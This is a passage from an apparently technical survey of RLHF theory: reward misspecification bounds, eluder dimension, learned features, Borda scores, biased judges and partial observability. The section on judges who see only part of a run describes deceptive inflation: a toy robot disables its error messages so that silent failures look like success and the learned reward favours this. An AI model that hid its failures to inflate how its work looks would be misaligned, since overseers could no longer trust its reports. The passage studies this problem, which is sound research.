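*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the two influences, bounding the harm by the reward error on the training data and a factor for how far the policy moves away from those data. We can get a simple bound of this kind from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let ρ be the probability of a run under the policy divided by its probability in the data. Then

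error in the policy's value ≤ √(average of ρ² over the data) × root mean square error on the data.

A robot that always does both tasks has ρ = 50 on 2% of the data and 0 on the rest, so the first factor is 7.1. The second factor, measured relative to parking, is 0.41. Their product is 2.9, close to the actual error of 2.8.

### A bound with an approximation term

Let ζ be the smallest number such that some allowed weights predict every return to within ζ, after adding a constant. In the mopping example, ζ is 0.75. With these weights, the predicted return difference for a pair is off by at most 2ζ. Since σ has slope at most 1/4, the predicted preference probability is off by at most ζ/2.

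The proof of Zhu and colleagues' error bound still works with one change. At the best approximating weights, the gradient of the loss no longer averages to zero, but the bias adds at most ζ/2 to its norm. If U is the largest uncertainty of any pair of policies, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses on average at most

U κ (√(d/n) + ζ) + 2ζ.

This is a short extension of their argument, not one of their theorems. Only the term with √(d/n) shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. With κ = 5.1, U = 2 and ζ = 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.61, so it allows an error about twelve times the approximation error ζ, however large n is.

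*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a reward first with fitting the policy directly with DPO when the reward model or the policy model is too simple. The analysis covers single responses with a KL penalty and assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy model can represent the best policy, DPO finds that policy, while reward learning can produce a strictly worse one. If only the policy model is too simple, reward learning finds the best policy that model can represent, and DPO may not.

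If both models are too simple in equivalent ways, the two methods return the same policy. In that case, a version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons from its current policy can do better than either. The table above suggests that this is because, when no candidate reward is correct, the choice of comparisons determines which errors remain in the fit.

### Larger classes that a learner can still handle

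One response to misspecification is to allow more reward functions. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how much harder this makes exploration. *Human-in-the-loop* applies it to functions that give the probability that a judge prefers one trajectory to another.

Fix a threshold c > 0. An input x is independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f₁ and f₂ such that

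√(Σᵢ (f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ))²) ≤ c, but f₁(x) − f₂(x) ≥ c.

An input x is independent of earlier inputs if two candidate reward functions can have nearly the same values on all of those inputs and still differ at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some threshold no smaller than c, every input is independent of those before it.

For linear functions of d features, the dimension is at most of order d log(LS/c), where L and S bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The logarithm appears because a learner that has seen small differences along a direction can still be wrong about larger differences along it. For example, runs that differ by one crumb reveal little about runs that differ by a whole room. The table omits constants and logarithms.

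| Candidate functions | Eluder dimension | For d = 10 and H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in d features | d | 10 |
| σ of a linear function | At most d(κ/4)² | 16 if κ = 5.1, 14,000 if κ = 150 |
| Linear in d features and all products of two of them | d(d + 1)/2 | 55 |
| One good trajectory among 2^H | About 2^H | 1,048,576 |

The products would fix the mopping example. Including all of them reduces ζ but increases d, the number of weights. With ten features, d rises from 10 to 55, so keeping the statistical part of the error bound the same takes 5.5 times as many comparisons. A larger class can also make learning infeasible, as in the bottom row, which is the earlier problem of the single good trajectory.

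The algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* selects policies in much the same way as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm. It fits the preference function and the transition model by least squares, and measures the uncertainty of a pair by how much its predictions vary among functions that fit the data nearly as well as the least-squares fit. Regret still grows like √T. The main drawback is again computation, because the learner must search over both sets of functions and policies that may depend on the whole history.

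For general function classes, Wu and Sun use a version of the eluder dimension that sums absolute differences instead of squared ones and is never larger than the standard version. With it, the number of questions scales better with the dimension but worse with T. In their theory for fixed datasets, Yang and colleagues assume a finite eluder dimension for differences in return.

Mao and colleagues define the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which is of order dH for linear MDPs. Their general bound also recovers the best known regret bounds for dueling bandits and for learning from outcomes at the end of an episode.

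These results still require the true function to be in the class, and they are of little use for neural networks because even a single ReLU neuron can have an exponentially large eluder dimension. The earlier result of Chen and colleagues for environments with low coverability applies to neural networks when its other conditions hold.

### Features that a network learns

When the features come from a language model, let ψ_W(τ) be the vector that its last hidden layer computes, where W stands for all the weights up to that layer. The reward is then

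r(τ) = ⟨ψ_W(τ), θ⟩.

With W fixed, this is the linear model from before. If W is trained too, the loss can have several local minima, and the average of two reward functions with different W may not be a function the network can represent. The statistical argument also fails, because the features then depend on the answers.

Suppose the owner compares 20 pairs of equally good runs, so each answer is a coin flip. A learner has 1,000 candidate features, each taking the value 1 or −1 at random on every pair. There is a 92% chance that at least one feature predicts 17 or more of the 20 answers, either directly or with its sign reversed. If the learner keeps a feature with 17 correct predictions, logistic regression gives it a weight of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.6, although the true weight is 0. The standard error would be correct if the learner had chosen that feature before seeing the answers,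 but neither it nor a bound that counts only the selected feature accounts for the search over all 1,000.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses feature learning in a simple case with two stages of training. The input x is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the reward is g(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a hidden direction and g is a polynomial that is bounded above.

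1. The neurons of a two-layer network adjust their directions, using samples weighted by the exponential of the observed reward divided by a temperature.
2. The learner freezes these directions and fits the last layer by weighted ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights.

The second stage is a linear problem with fixed features. The number of samples the first stage needs depends on the shape of g. Finding a rough estimate of w takes on the order of max(d, d^(p−1)) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here p is the lowest degree at which some function of the reward correlates with the Hermite polynomial of that degree along w.

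The weighting matters because the reward itself may correlate with these polynomials only at a higher degree. Lowering the exponent from 3 to 2 cuts the number of samples from order d² to order d, or from about a million to about a thousand when d = 1,000. Higuchi and colleagues prove that this works at any fixed temperature above a threshold that does not depend on d. They suggest lowering the temperature only after the network has found the direction, because otherwise a few misleading samples with high rewards can dominate.

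Higuchi and colleagues also stress that a small average error does not guarantee a good policy. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds against an accurately rated response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their theorem assumes noisy numerical scores and normally distributed inputs, so extending it to a judge's comparisons of text would need further work.

Evidence on frozen features in real reward models is limited. Shi, Song and colleagues trained reward models based on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, to judge harmlessness. In one experiment, they froze all layers except the last block and the linear output. A policy trained on this weak reward model did worse than one trained with DPO, as their theory predicts. They compared the weak model with the ground-truth reward model, not with a learned model whose layers were all trainable,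 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing.

They also cite work by Yao and colleagues (2025), who kept the features of a pre-trained reward model fixed and found that a new output layer can be effective with only 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. Such sparsity can reduce the amount of data needed. For a two-token task with k nonzero weights out of d, Shi, Song and colleagues prove that a suitable sparse estimator achieves a squared error of order k log d/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n for large n. The sparsity disappears in DPO because the policy must also encode expected future rewards, which depend on both the reward and the original language model. With d = 4,096 and 5% nonzero weights, k log d is about 1,700, so the formulas suggest only a 2.4-fold advantage in squared error, ignoring constants.

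### Answers that reflect value instead of reward

A judge can answer consistently without revealing the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a judge who compares states by the future reward they lead to. In its example, the agent can pass through a state with reward −1 to reach one with a large reward M, after which it returns to the start. The judge favors the state with reward −1 because it leads to the state with reward M.

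With unlimited comparisons, the learner's best-fitting reward is the value of each state plus a constant. This reward predicts every answer correctly, but an agent that maximizes it stays in the costly state forever, even though that state is only a means to the goal. The agent's true reward then averages −1 per step. If M is 10 and each attempt to reach the costly state succeeds half the time, the best policy averages 2.25 per step.

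### Preferences without a common scale

Other judges have no underlying reward. Suppose the owner compares three cleaning programs, and the table below gives the probability that the owner prefers the row program to the column program.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| C | 45% | 10% | 50% | 35% |

Program A beats both others, but B has the highest average win rate, also called the Borda score. No set of BTL returns could produce this table, because under BTL the program that beats both others has the highest return and therefore the highest average win rate. The learner therefore needs a definition of "best", such as beating every other program or having the highest average win rate.

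*Human-in-the-loop* obtains regret of order √T without requiring a reward. It assumes only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, as A does here. When preferences are cyclic, there may be no such policy among those available, but some program always has the highest Borda score.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study learning with Borda scores when the preferences may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In each state, the learner picks two of K options, the judge compares them, and the pair can affect the next state. With S states, H steps per episode and known transitions, every algorithm has regret of at least order

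(H³SK)^{1/3} T^{2/3}

on some problem, once T is at least SK. One of their algorithms matches this bound up to logarithms.

The power 2/3 arises because the learner needs bad options to measure the Borda score. Comparing A with B cannot show how well either does against C. Suppose the learner spends N rounds on comparisons with poor options, each adding a constant amount of regret. It then knows the scores to within about 1/√N, and this error can add regret of about T/√N over the remaining rounds. The total, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is of order T^{2/3}, and the regret is then of order T^{2/3} too. For a million rounds, T^{2/3} is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

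In Tsuchiya and colleagues' hard problem, the informative comparisons also move the learner to states with larger losses for the rest of the episode. If the chosen options did not affect the next state, the bound would be smaller by a factor of H^{1/3}. In every state it visits, their algorithm has a small fixed probability of comparing a random pair of options. A single random comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the scores of all K options.

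The judge in this model compares options at each state, and Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that neither this model nor trajectory comparison directly reduces to the other. The two models coincide when every episode has one step and starts in the same state, so the T^{2/3} rate also applies to Borda scores for these one-step trajectories. This does not establish how the rate depends on the horizon when the judge compares longer trajectories.

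### Several imperfect judges

Asking more people can average out random errors, but not a bias they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M judges who all compare the learner's run with a run of a fixed reference policy. Each judge's preference probabilities may deviate from those of an ideal judge, as long as the deviations add up to at most ω over T episodes. In terms of T, M and ω, their algorithm has regret of order

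√(T/M) + ω,

and every algorithm has regret of at least the larger of the two terms on some problem.

For T = 10,000 and ω = 50, four judges bring the first term down to 50. Adding more judges helps little, because that doesn't reduce the second term. A learner that pools all answers and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T, which is 5,000 here. The algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons where a small bias could have a large effect on the fit.

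The guarantee is useful only if the total deviation ω grows more slowly than T. If a judge's preference probabilities are off by 5 percentage points in every episode, ω is 0.05T and the regret bound grows linearly. The bound also grows linearly when people persistently want different things, like the two people who shared a robot and valued a clean room at 2 and at 0. The model also assumes that one ideal judge is correct, so it provides no way to balance these people's interests.

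### Judges who see only part of a run

The judge may use the right reward but be mistaken about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that she sees only some observations of a trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and follows the BTL model with the expected return under that belief. A learner that ignores her limited observations learns how good each trajectory looks to her, which may differ from its true return.

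Suppose the robot's owner reads only its log. The robot can switch off its error messages, but this also disables a sensor and lowers its chance of crossing the rug from 60% to 50%. If it gets stuck with the messages off, the log is silent. When the log is silent, the owner assigns probability 0.8 to a clean hall and 0.2 to a stuck robot, and so values a silent log at 0.8.

| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
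|---|---|---|
| Try the living room with messages on | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Try the living room with messages off | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.0 |

The learned reward favours switching the messages off. This incentive would disappear if the owner, after seeing a log with no messages, thought there was less than a 40% chance that the hall was clean.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the best policy partly because it makes the judge overestimate its runs more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where a policy gives up true return to stop the judge from underestimating its runs. In one example, an agent installing software produces a long log, even though the user dislikes it, because the user would otherwise doubt that the installation had succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that, if observations are deterministic, a policy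 optimal only for the apparent return must show at least one of these behaviours relative to a policy optimal only for the true return.

If the learner knows the judge's beliefs and the reward is linear, it can model them by replacing the features of each run with their average under her belief. The preferences are then linear in these averaged features, which may contain less information than the original ones. In the robot's log, a silently cleaned hall and a silent failure always have the same averaged features, a mixture of the two outcomes. Subtracting 1 from the return of the former and adding 4 to that of the latter changes none of the judge's answers, since the average change under her belief is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. But this change would make trying with the messages off worth 3. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy.

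Lang and colleagues show that the data determine the return only up to a constant and any change that a change in the state rewards can produce and that averages to zero under the judge's belief for every observation. If only the constant is undetermined, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred return. In four tests with simulated judges, ignoring the judge's limited view never produced the optimal policy, while modelling it did so three times. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the data were still ambiguous.

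*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot observe the state. The true reward is linear in features of the hidden state, so its expected value is linear in the average features under a correct belief. A reward model that uses only the latest observation can be misspecified, because histories with different expected rewards can end in the same observation. The learner therefore estimates a model of the environment, updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses the average features under that belief in the BTL likelihood.

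The bound on the error in the reward weights has three terms: one that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, one from errors in the learned model of the environment, and one from regularization. As with ζ, more comparisons cannot remove the model error. That requires a better model, which the learner can estimate from unlabelled trajectories. A reward that is nonlinear in the features would add an approximation term.

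To keep errors in the belief from building up over time, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the influence of past states fades quickly. If the same action is taken in any two states, the distributions of the next state must overlap enough. When the observation distributions of any two states overlap by half, the next-state distributions must overlap by more than 60%. A robot whose position depends reliably on where it was a moment ago would not satisfy this condition. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such a robot, although the method may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.
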